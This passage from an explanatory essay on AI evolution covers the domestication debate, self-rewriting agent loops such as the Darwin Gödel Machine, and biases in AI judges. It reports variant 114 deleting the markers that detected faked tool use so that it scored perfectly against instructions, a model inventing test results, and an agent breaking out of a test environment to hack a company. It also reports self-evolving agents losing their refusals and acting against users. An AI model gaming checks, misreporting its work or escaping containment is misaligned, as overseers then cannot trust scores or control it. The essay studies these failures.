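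They do not equate "domesticated" with "safe", since a military could breed AI systems to be lethal while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources over many generations. They call this going feral.

### When breeders select for intelligence

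*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by Viktor Müller and colleagues, argued that this danger was closer than it seemed. Müller studies the evolution of viruses. His co-authors include Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote a classic book on the major transitions in evolution. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. Its breeder and ecosystem scenarios match what Boudry and Friederich call domestication and going feral, but Müller and colleagues are less reassured by people's role as breeders.

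Their main objection is that AI developers, unlike people who breed livestock or fruit trees, select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". The skills that let an agent plan a long project or find an error in code could also help it recognize a test or get around a restriction. Developers would improve those skills deliberately because customers pay for them.

Boudry set out the case for domestication at length on his own site, then restated it in Quillette in May 2026. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he replies that greater ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and the machines now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a drive for dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

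The chess example shows that a system can become extremely good at one task without acquiring new motives. But a chess program's ability is confined to the board, so improving it doesn't help the program understand its operators, whereas a general-purpose agent's abilities extend to people, tests and computer networks. Control can weaken even if an agent has no motives, because the people evaluating it may no longer be able to tell good work from work that only looks good. If they reward both equally, they can't steer the lineage toward good work.

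Müller and colleagues also argue that Boudry and Friederich assume central control over copying. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that this is how people bred dogs and crops. Thousands of farmers made their own choices, and because their preferences differed, they produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. This works as long as preferences differ, but if most users want a system that is cheap, persuasive and willing to do anything they ask, thousands of independent choices can favor the same traits.

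Selection also continues after a model's release. A developer may select for docility, while a social media platform selects for engagement and criminals select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts that this may do harm, but says people are still breeding AI systems for human purposes, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. If the question is whether the traits that spread serve people, harmful breeding is part of the problem, whether or not it counts as blind evolution. Boudry's distinction does matter for the remedy, because a government can regulate a tobacco company but not natural selection in the wild.

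They also disagree about how AI systems acquire new traits. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps, which mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such borrowing to the way bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. Müller and colleagues say a language model might work out what it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides it. Borrowing makes AI development less like textbook evolution, but it could also let a harmful trait spread faster.

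### If copies escaped

Antibiotics also show how efforts to remove AI systems that copied themselves in the wild could go wrong. Any method that fails to eliminate them all favors those best able to evade it. Suppose there are a million ordinary copies and 100 copies of a more evasive variant, and each sweep removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. Ignoring any copying between sweeps, about 10,000 ordinary and 50 evasive copies remain after one sweep, and 100 and 25 after two, so the evasive variant's share rises from 0.01 percent to 20 percent. There are far fewer copies in total, but those left are harder to find on average and may multiply again.

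Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. He still doubts that it would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades, and parasites seldom drive their hosts to extinction. Defenders would also have well-behaved AI systems to help track down the feral ones. He allows one exception, a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, but considers it very implausible.

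The comparison with computer viruses is useful but incomplete. Some viruses alter their own code, but a human programmer generally has to invent a new kind of attack. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses that evolvable AI could improve its function by design and pass on acquired traits, without waiting for random mutations. Boudry's defense also relies on the defenders' AI systems remaining docile while people make them ever better at hunting other AI systems. Making them better at this is the kind of selection for cognitive ability that worries Müller and colleagues.

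A condensed version of Boudry's objections appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, with a reply in which Müller and colleagues invoked the precautionary principle. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that the principle tends to ignore the harm that giving up a technology can cause. He cited opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuel pollution.

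He also argues that current language models don't really deceive anyone. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes spread if the patterns fool predators. Boudry says a deployed language model gets no such feedback, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives people. Yet in his earlier essay he argued that companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases. If so, a model's behavior today affects which traits its successors inherit, and deception that companies detect lowers a lineage's fitness. By the same reasoning, deception that pleases customers and escapes detection could raise fitness.

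Boudry adds that language models have no drives and do nothing until someone gives them a task. Commenters on the essay pointed to agents that now pursue goals over long periods, and to an incident in which a system running OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that an AI system can do serious damage in pursuit of a goal without having evolved a drive to survive, but it isn't evidence that selection produced the behavior or that the agents were reproducing in the wild.

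The two sides are closer on policy than their argument suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Müller and colleagues want people to keep absolute, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper on the ethics of evolving robots, proposed similar controls for physical robots. They would reproduce only at a central facility, where people could test each new robot, limit daily production and use a kill switch to stop the process. Software is harder to confine to one place because copying it doesn't require a factory. Rana and Singh therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the system around a model as well as the model itself, since an ordinary model could become part of an evolving population if other software copied, varied and selected it.

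### Humans and AI as one individual

Hendrycks and Müller's group both describe AI systems that might replace people or dominate them. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have considered whether people and AI could instead merge into a single unit of evolution. Biologists call such a change an evolutionary transition in individuality. The structures that power our cells, for example, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of their work, cites people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign and says the outcome will depend on how societies govern the technology.

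Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that dependence alone would not be enough, because children would also have to inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect reproduction. This could happen if parents' AI devices passed their algorithms to the children's devices. *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account of Rainey's later work, adds that selection could act on each combination of people and AI as a whole only if these combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their organization.

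Current AI products don't fit this description very well. If a company sends the same update to every customer, families have no distinct AI lineages to pass on. Models are also replaced much faster than human generations, so a child would probably inherit little of the system that helped the parents.

Such a transition might not be a disaster if it occurred. In heise online's *Research*, a news report on the work, Hochberg describes it as neither unusual nor necessarily threatening. He says such transitions often reduce the autonomy of the parts, but have also produced more complex and stable forms of organization, such as insect societies. This example is only partly reassuring, because most ants in a colony are sterile workers. Selection on a combined individual would favor whatever helped it reproduce. Its human part might be safe from replacement but have little say in how it lived.

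### If the breeder is an AI system

Domestication reassures us because the breeder is a person, or at least an organization that people run. Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that direct their own evolution. They see no reason to expect selection by such systems to be blinder than selection by people, because the systems would have foresight and choose by explicit criteria. Boudry and Friederich also ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a process as clumsy as blind natural selection.

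But selection with foresight serves people only if the breeder's criteria serve them. Boudry and Friederich make this point about fighting dogs, which some breeders made vicious on purpose. An AI breeder could just as deliberately select for something that nobody wants. It wouldn't have to be selfish, either. If an AI judge had learned to give higher scores to confident answers, it would favor overconfident systems in every generation, even though neither the judge nor its developers had intended that.

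AI breeders might still be useful when people can no longer evaluate systems more capable than themselves. An AI judge as capable as those systems might catch problems that people would miss, which would partly answer Müller and colleagues' worry about cognitive ability. Hendrycks's coalition of AI systems and Boudry's docile hunters both rely on something like this. But the less people understand about the systems under evaluation, the harder it is for them to check the judge. Even if they examined it thoroughly once, before giving it the job, it is unclear what would keep its criteria from drifting afterwards if it also helped to choose and train its replacement.

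## 2025 and 2026: AI systems that rewrite their own code

Other well-documented systems that rewrite their own code divide the work much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. A model proposes the changes, and people write the rules for evaluation, choice and allocation in advance.

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which can change any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the change will help. *Goedel Machines*, his account of the design, argues that such rewrites would be globally optimal, within the limits on proof discovered by the logician Kurt Gödel. In practice, such proofs are not feasible. For instance, giving a programming agent an extra testing tool may confuse the model that has to use it, even though the tool seems obviously useful.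 The newer systems therefore make the change first and then test whether the agent scores better.

They share a loop:

1. Store the variants. Software keeps an archive, which starts with a program that people supplied.
2. Pick a parent. Fixed code does this with a formula that people wrote. This is an allocation decision, because a variant that is never picked gets no computing power for offspring.
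3. Propose a change. A language model does this, usually after reading the parent's earlier results.
4. Test the child. Fixed code runs it on tasks that people chose and counts the successes.
5. Keep or discard the child. Fixed code applies a rule that people wrote.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out. A person sets the budget.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple programming agent, which consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each of 80 iterations produced one new agent from an existing one, its parent. A second model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's record of a failed task and proposed one general improvement, and the parent then made that change to its own code. The o1 step stayed the same as the agents evolved.

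The team scored agents on two sets of programming tasks. In SWE-bench, agents fix real problems reported in Python projects, while Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several languages. To save money, the team first tested each new agent on 10 tasks and gave more tasks only to those that did well enough.

A child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, however low its score. About 51 percent of the SWE-bench children met that standard. Most of the selection therefore happened in the choice of parents. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

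*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total for the archive. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children, the second solves 40 percent and has none, and the third solves 20 percent and has none. Their weights are about 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are 24, 65 and 11 percent. The formula favors good agents that have had few chances to reproduce, and it never rules out a weak one.

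The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Descendants had learned to view a few lines of a file at a time and to replace a single passage. Some made several attempts at a task and had another model choose the best, so the loop had produced agents that used an AI judge of their own. The details of a change could greatly affect the score. Li and colleagues point out that two agents both set out to add finer-grained editing, but one scored 23.3 percent and the other 40.5.

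Zhang's team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every change, SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points, so the agents' growing skill at modifying themselves can account for at most about 11 points of the full system's 30-point gain. Keeping old variants mattered more; a system that kept only its latest version could get stuck after a bad change. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent did worse than their parents.

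These comparisons don't hold spending constant, since a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the runs without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Three repeat runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7 percent.

The improvements also carried over to some other models. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during evolution, the original agent solved 19 percent of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the original with either of two Claude models substituted. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot result is only weak evidence of that.

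### How variant 114 got a perfect score

In a separate experiment, the team used the loop to correct a fault in Claude. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and invented its results, including reports that every test had passed, without running anything.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Each agent tried three tasks and could earn up to 2 points, depending on whether it avoided imitation and whether it used real tools throughout.

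Over 150 iterations, variant 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried methods such as deleting invented results from the output. Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, although it was instructed to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so the checking program found nothing, but the fault remained.

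This change resembles the GenProg candidate that deleted the files containing the correct answers, except that it came from a language model rather than random mutation. It isn't clear that the model was trying to cheat. Its comment in the code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which looks like routine tidying, and a reviewer in a hurry might well have approved the change.

The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. The team found that this kind of gaming happened more often when agents could see the code, so hiding it helped but did not eliminate the problem. By score alone, variant 114 was the best agent in the archive. People discovered its gaming by looking at what it had changed.

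The main experiment had a similar weak point. The researchers gave o1 the private tests that the agent had failed so that it could diagnose the failures, and o1 could have suggested writing the answers into the agent's code. The researchers inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

### Rating an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula assumes that an agent with a high score will have good offspring. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) that this assumption often fails. They compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with SICA, another agent that edits its own code. In SICA, the agent with the best score makes the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

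Wang's team measured how closely the number that guides each system's search matched the later success of an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The two systems that relied on an agent's own score had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on the two benchmarks. The team's method, which looks at descendants, reached 0.63 on one and 0.78 on the other.

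The method takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's rating is the fraction of tests that its clade has passed. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent P passes 30, but its two children pass only 12 and 15, so its clade has passed 57 of 180, or 32 percent. Agent Q passes 24, and its children pass 33 and 36, so its clade has passed 93 of 180, or 52 percent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make P nearly twice as likely as Q to become a parent again. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor Q, which seems to be easier to improve.

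A clade's rating also rests on more tests than a single agent's, so luck affects it less. The system chooses parents partly at random, so that clades with few tests can still be chosen, and its choices become less random as the budget runs out. It also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one. In the earlier systems, a new agent that failed nine tasks in a row would keep using up tests while a more promising older agent waited.

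Wang and colleagues found an agent that scored 56.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The best agents from the two older systems scored 50 and 53.3 percent, and the team reports using 2.38 times less processor time. The lead over the better of the two is only about three points, and SICA ran into repeated errors after spending 45 percent of its budget. When the team ran their evolved agent with a stronger model, GPT-5, on a related set of tasks, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agent.

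They also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's eventual success could do what a Gödel machine does. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that every modification uses the same share of it. The real system can only estimate each clade's success from the descendants that exist so far.

This way of choosing parents makes it less useful to inspect agents one at a time, because an agent can spread based on what its descendants do. It could also help people if the tests covered safety, because an agent that behaved well but tended to produce unsafe descendants would no longer be chosen as a parent. In a theory published in April 2026, the long-run growth of a lineage is similarly decisive.

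### Agents that rewrite the way they improve

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed the fixed step that used o1 to generate instructions on what agents should improve. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs tasks and another modifies the whole program, including itself. The underlying language model stays fixed.

On the Polyglot sample, hyperagents improved from 14 to 34 percent, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had tailored them to programming. The team also had them predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Over five runs, their median accuracy on new papers was 71 percent, compared with 63 percent for an existing human-designed reviewing agent. The starting agent scored zero only because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format.

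The unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on the same task. When people rewrote its instructions for reviewing papers, it reached 59 percent, and the hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that hyperagents can make an adjustment themselves that previously needed an engineer, but not that they make it better than an engineer does.

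The researchers tested whether the agents had become better at improving other agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on other tasks, froze the part that makes modifications, and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader of math olympiad solutions. The original modifying part typically produced no improvement, while the evolved parts improved the graders substantially. The evolved parts had added features such as a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed.

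Some of these tasks are close to the breeder's own work. Predicting acceptance and grading proofs are forms of evaluation, and in another task the agents wrote the reward used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The team evolved the agents on writing rewards for walking, then asked them for a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. The better agents rewarded jumping, while others only made the robot stand tall. In each task, people had fixed the standard for judging the agents, such as human reviewers' decisions, human grades or the robot's measured height.

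Other successors don't keep an archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working on a task, so there is no separate child agent to test before it starts work.

### AlphaEvolve and the models it runs on

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is mainly a tool for improving other programs, but some of those programs help build the models that AlphaEvolve uses. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of language models that edit an algorithm's code directly. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs with high scores return to the database, under rules that also preserve variety. This requirement is stricter than that of the Darwin Gödel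 Machine, whose archive accepts any child that can still edit code.

According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule data-center work that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also made a routine used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The routine had therefore taken up only about 5 percent of training time. Ten such savings would shorten training by a little less than 10 percent, so it would take many improvements of this size to change the pace of development much.

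AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Google DeepMind (2025) says the proposal had to pass checks that the circuit still worked correctly before engineers could put it into an upcoming chip. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip's designers confirmed the change. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next chips, according to *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an unsigned repost of a company announcement.

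Changes like these affect how quickly and cheaply Google can train a model. They have little effect on how the model behaves toward people, because a faster circuit must still produce the same results. They are also unusually easy to check, because multiplication has a right answer, while there is no comparable specification for an honest or considerate reply.

Even in mathematics, writing the selection criterion can take a lot of work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before it reliably led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A company that wanted to select AI systems that are good for people would face the same problem, and it could not use a proof to check whether it had succeeded.

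### Does safe behavior survive?

The programming benchmarks in these loops did not measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so an agent could have stopped refusing them without lowering its score. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether this happens in other self-improving systems. They studied agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow, and compared several of them before and after the changes.

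Their workflow experiment most resembles the selection loop. A system called AFlow searched for the best way to arrange several calls to a fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B, and judged each arrangement by how well it solved programming problems. After 20 iterations, the researchers tested the best arrangement on requests for harmful code. It refused 5.6 percent of them, whereas the original had refused 36.3 percent.

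The winning workflow looked harmless because it only produced three answers and combined them. But the combining step favored detailed answers. When one program really communicated with an attacker's server and another only printed messages pretending to, it selected the real one. A preference for thorough answers may help with ordinary programming, but here it also made the system more dangerous, even though nobody had selected for obedience to harmful requests.

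In the memory experiment, a programming agent called SE-Agent wrote down strategies from its past work and consulted them on later tasks. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. After three rounds on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code. Shao's team then tried a simple remedy for each system, instructing SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules and AFlow's combining step to pay attention to safety.

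| System and measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: carried out harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow: carried out harmful request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The remedies helped, but neither system returned to its earlier level. The before-and-after figures also leave the cause uncertain. SE-Agent was given a long passage about programming the second time, and other text of that length might also have made it less likely to refuse.

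Shao and colleagues ran another experiment with a clearer control. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. Without the history, seven leading models gave no unsafe responses. With it, they acted against the interests of users or businesses in 71.8 percent of cases on average. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

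The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the result shows how easily past ratings can mislead an agent, but not how often such histories would arise. One did arise in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations. The agent's behavior was stable until it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The team used only ten test questions at each check, so the timing is more informative than the exact rate.

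The experiments on weights matter most for future loops. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and trains itself by solving them. Every model the team tested became less safe after this training. When the team repeated the training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten, it declined gradually. The decline did not require openly harmful training data. Further safety training raised one model's score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original score.

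The results for tools are weaker evidence of change over time. Agents that made a tool for one task and reused it for another behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of tests on average, but there is no earlier measurement to compare this with. The team also offered agents public software containing hidden malicious code, and the best model rejected it only 7.3 percent of the time. A direct instruction to consider safety raised that rate to 69 percent, so the lack of such an instruction explains much of the failure.

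AI judges, which have biases of their own, scored many of these tests, though people also judged the 40 memory cases. None of the systems was a Darwin or Huxley-Gödel Machine. Zhang's team reported no harmful or malicious behavior in their agents and suggested adding safety to the score. That is sensible, because in Shao's experiments nobody was scoring the behavior that faded. But variant 114 got a perfect score on a property that was being scored, so a high score would not be enough and people would still have to read the code changes.

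### What would pass the criterion to the machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and its two successors, the model's weights stay fixed and the agents inherit ordinary code, so people can read each change, trace it through the archive and restore an earlier version. A fixed model also keeps what its developer trained into it, although Shao's results show that new instructions and workflows can weaken the effects of that training without changing the weights.

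People could give up more control of the process by letting agents edit the rule for picking parents. Zhang's team observed that this rule is just code, but kept it fixed because of the cost. Testing a new rule requires running a whole search with it. At $22,000 a run, trying ten rules once each on SWE-bench would cost $220,000. *Hyperagents* reports preliminary experiments with an editable rule, but keeps the rule fixed in its main experiments.

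As long as people supply the tests, an agent that chooses which agents become parents doesn't control what counts as success. Zhang's team also proposed letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. If a model wrote those tasks, it would influence which abilities agents are selected for. People could keep the final decision by judging each new set of tasks against an outside test that the agents can't edit.

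If the system approved its own tests by the scores they produced, it would immediately adopt a change like variant 114's, because the easiest way to raise scores is to give all work full marks. People would probably notice a failure that crude, as GenProg's researchers did, but a test that graded most work sensibly but got one thing wrong could stay in use much longer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers also hope that later versions will rewrite their own training programs and so change the model itself. Reading a descendant's code would then no longer show people what it had inherited, and they would depend more heavily on the tests.

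Part of the selection criterion can move to a machine even if a system doesn't edit its own evaluator. Programming tasks come with tests that a computer can run, but much of what people want from AI, such as a helpful explanation or a well-judged refusal, has no such test. Developers often rely on AI judges to evaluate these responses.

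## 2025 and 2026: AI systems as judges and teachers of other models

A model can change another model without editing its code. As a judge, it scores the other model's answers, and those scores determine which behaviors get strengthened in training or which candidate model a company keeps. As a teacher, it writes text that the other model is trained on.

Suppose a model in training writes eight answers to a question about a rash. A judge gives each of the four confident answers 7.5 out of 10 and each of the four cautious ones 6.5. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the average of 7 more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. The next time someone asks about a rash, the model is slightly more likely to sound confident. After many thousands of questions, it may sound confident about nearly everything, including subjects it often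 gets wrong.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as having models attempt many solutions to a task and then training them on the successful ones. If an AI judge decides which solutions succeeded, it is also a teacher, because it chooses what the next model learns from.

### Do judges favor their own writing?

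A judge that preferred its own model's writing would tend to pick successors that wrote the same way. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, called this bias self-preference and distinguished it from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from that of other models or people. A model could prefer its own style without recognizing it as its own, but they found a link between self-preference and self-recognition in three models that judged summaries.

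Later tests found a smaller and less consistent effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reviews many of them. Neither Davidson and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues found that models consistently recognize their own text. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text predictable, so this preference can look like favoritism. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own model's answers, and nine favored the other model's.

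Some self-preference is also justified, because a model that is good at a task should often prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei et al., 2025) separated cases in which the judge's own answer was better from cases in which it was worse. Much of the self-preference of capable models fell into the first group. Stronger models got answers wrong less often, but when they did, they were more biased toward those answers than weaker models were toward theirs.

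In a lineage of models, a judge's preference for related models may matter more than its preference for its own output, because companies often use an old model to help evaluate a new one. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Awuni and colleagues in which judges favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no judge scored its own output. Philipp and colleagues found advantages of 6.6 and 11.5 points for related models on medical questions.

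### A shared preference for text written by models

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked whether models favor text by any model over text by people. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 write their own versions. The same models then chose between what were presented as two different items but were really a person's and a model's descriptions of the same item.

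The researchers tried to keep the content of the human and model texts the same. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models read the full text without its abstract and had to write an abstract of roughly the same length as the original. For films, the models got only the title and year, so their summaries may have differed from the human ones in content as well as style.

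The instructions resembled what a user might ask an assistant. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an early version of the paper, includes the prompt for products, which told the model that its client wanted a decision and that it had to choose one product even if they were functionally almost identical. The model therefore had to decide which product to buy, and good prose was at most weak evidence about that.

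Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, were given the same choices without being told who had written each description. The only model-written descriptions they saw were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item that a model had described.

| Item | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
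| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The product result is hard to explain by quality alone, since people usually preferred the human descriptions and the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. The results for papers and films are weaker, and both people and the models liked GPT-4's versions. The human test had only thirteen participants, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. They add that the models may be responding to signs of a human writer's race, class or gender, which would make the preference partly a familiar social bias.

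Models often choose an option because of its position. GPT-4, for example, picked the first of two films about 73 percent of the time when it judged its own summaries. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would choose model-written text exactly half the time. Position bias can therefore hide a preference for model-written text, and some of the models' figures in the table may be too low.

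Żatuchin used the same data to test whether each model also had a special liking for its own text. He treated the share of choices that model *j* gave to text by model *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*] + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *μ* is a baseline, *a*ᵢ measures how readily models in general choose text by *i*, *b*ⱼ measures how readily *j* chooses text by any model, and *e*ᵢⱼ is noise. *γ* applies only when a model judges its own text. For products, models chose their own text over human text 78.8 percent of the time and other models' text over human text 77.5 percent of the time, so *γ* was 1.3 points. Across all three types of item, *γ* was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, which is consistent with no effect.

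The test had a 97 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, but little chance of detecting one of 1 or 2. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so the result could affect his business, though his calculations use public data.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, so replacing any one of them with another would still have favored machine-written text. If each model had favored only its own writing, a company could have balanced the biases by using judges from several developers, but this doesn't cancel out a bias that all the judges share.

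Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't afford a good writing assistant might lose jobs or sales to those who can. They also worry that if AI agents later trade on their own account, they might come to deal mainly with one another. Similar preferences could affect the selection of AI systems, because a candidate that writes in the style judges prefer has an advantage unrelated to how well it serves its users.

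### How a small bias grows

Imagine a large pool of candidate models, half of which have some trait that doesn't affect quality, such as a confident tone. In each round, software pairs the candidates at random, a judge picks one from each pair, and each winner leaves two copies. When only one candidate in a pair has the trait, the judge picks it 52 percent of the time. If *p* is the share of candidates with the trait, their share in the next round is

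*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.52 = *p* + 0.04*p*(1 − *p*).

The first term covers pairs in which both candidates have the trait, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share rises from 50 percent to about 60 percent after 10 rounds, 88 percent after 50 and 98 percent after 100. If the judge picked the candidate with the trait in 60 percent of mixed pairs, the share would reach 89 percent after 10 rounds.

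The calculation assumes that copies inherit the trait exactly, that the judge never changes and that nothing else favors or opposes the trait. None of these assumptions holds in real development. For example, engineers replace judges, and customers may complain. If people made one in five of the comparisons and picked the trait only 40 percent of the time in mixed pairs, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 49.6 percent, and the trait would slowly become rarer. If people liked the trait too, as they often like flattery, their choices would speed up its spread.

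A two-point bias is also easy to miss. About one in nine unbiased judges would, by chance, pick the trait at least 520 times in 1,000 comparisons of mixed pairs. Engineers would need about 5,000 comparisons to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the bias by the usual statistical standard, and they would first have to suspect that particular trait.

### Teaching a preference through numbers

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's data even when the data have nothing to do with the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning. Judges can only respond to what a model writes, so they may miss some of what it passes on.

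In their main experiment, the team instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Software discarded any reply that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. This removed 23 to 38 percent of each teacher model's 30,000 replies, and the team kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favorite animal. It named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

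The team repeated this with four other animals and five trees, and every student shifted toward its teacher's choice. Students did not shift this way when the numbers came from a teacher with no special instruction, or from one instructed to love a different animal, so training on lists of numbers does not cause the change by itself.

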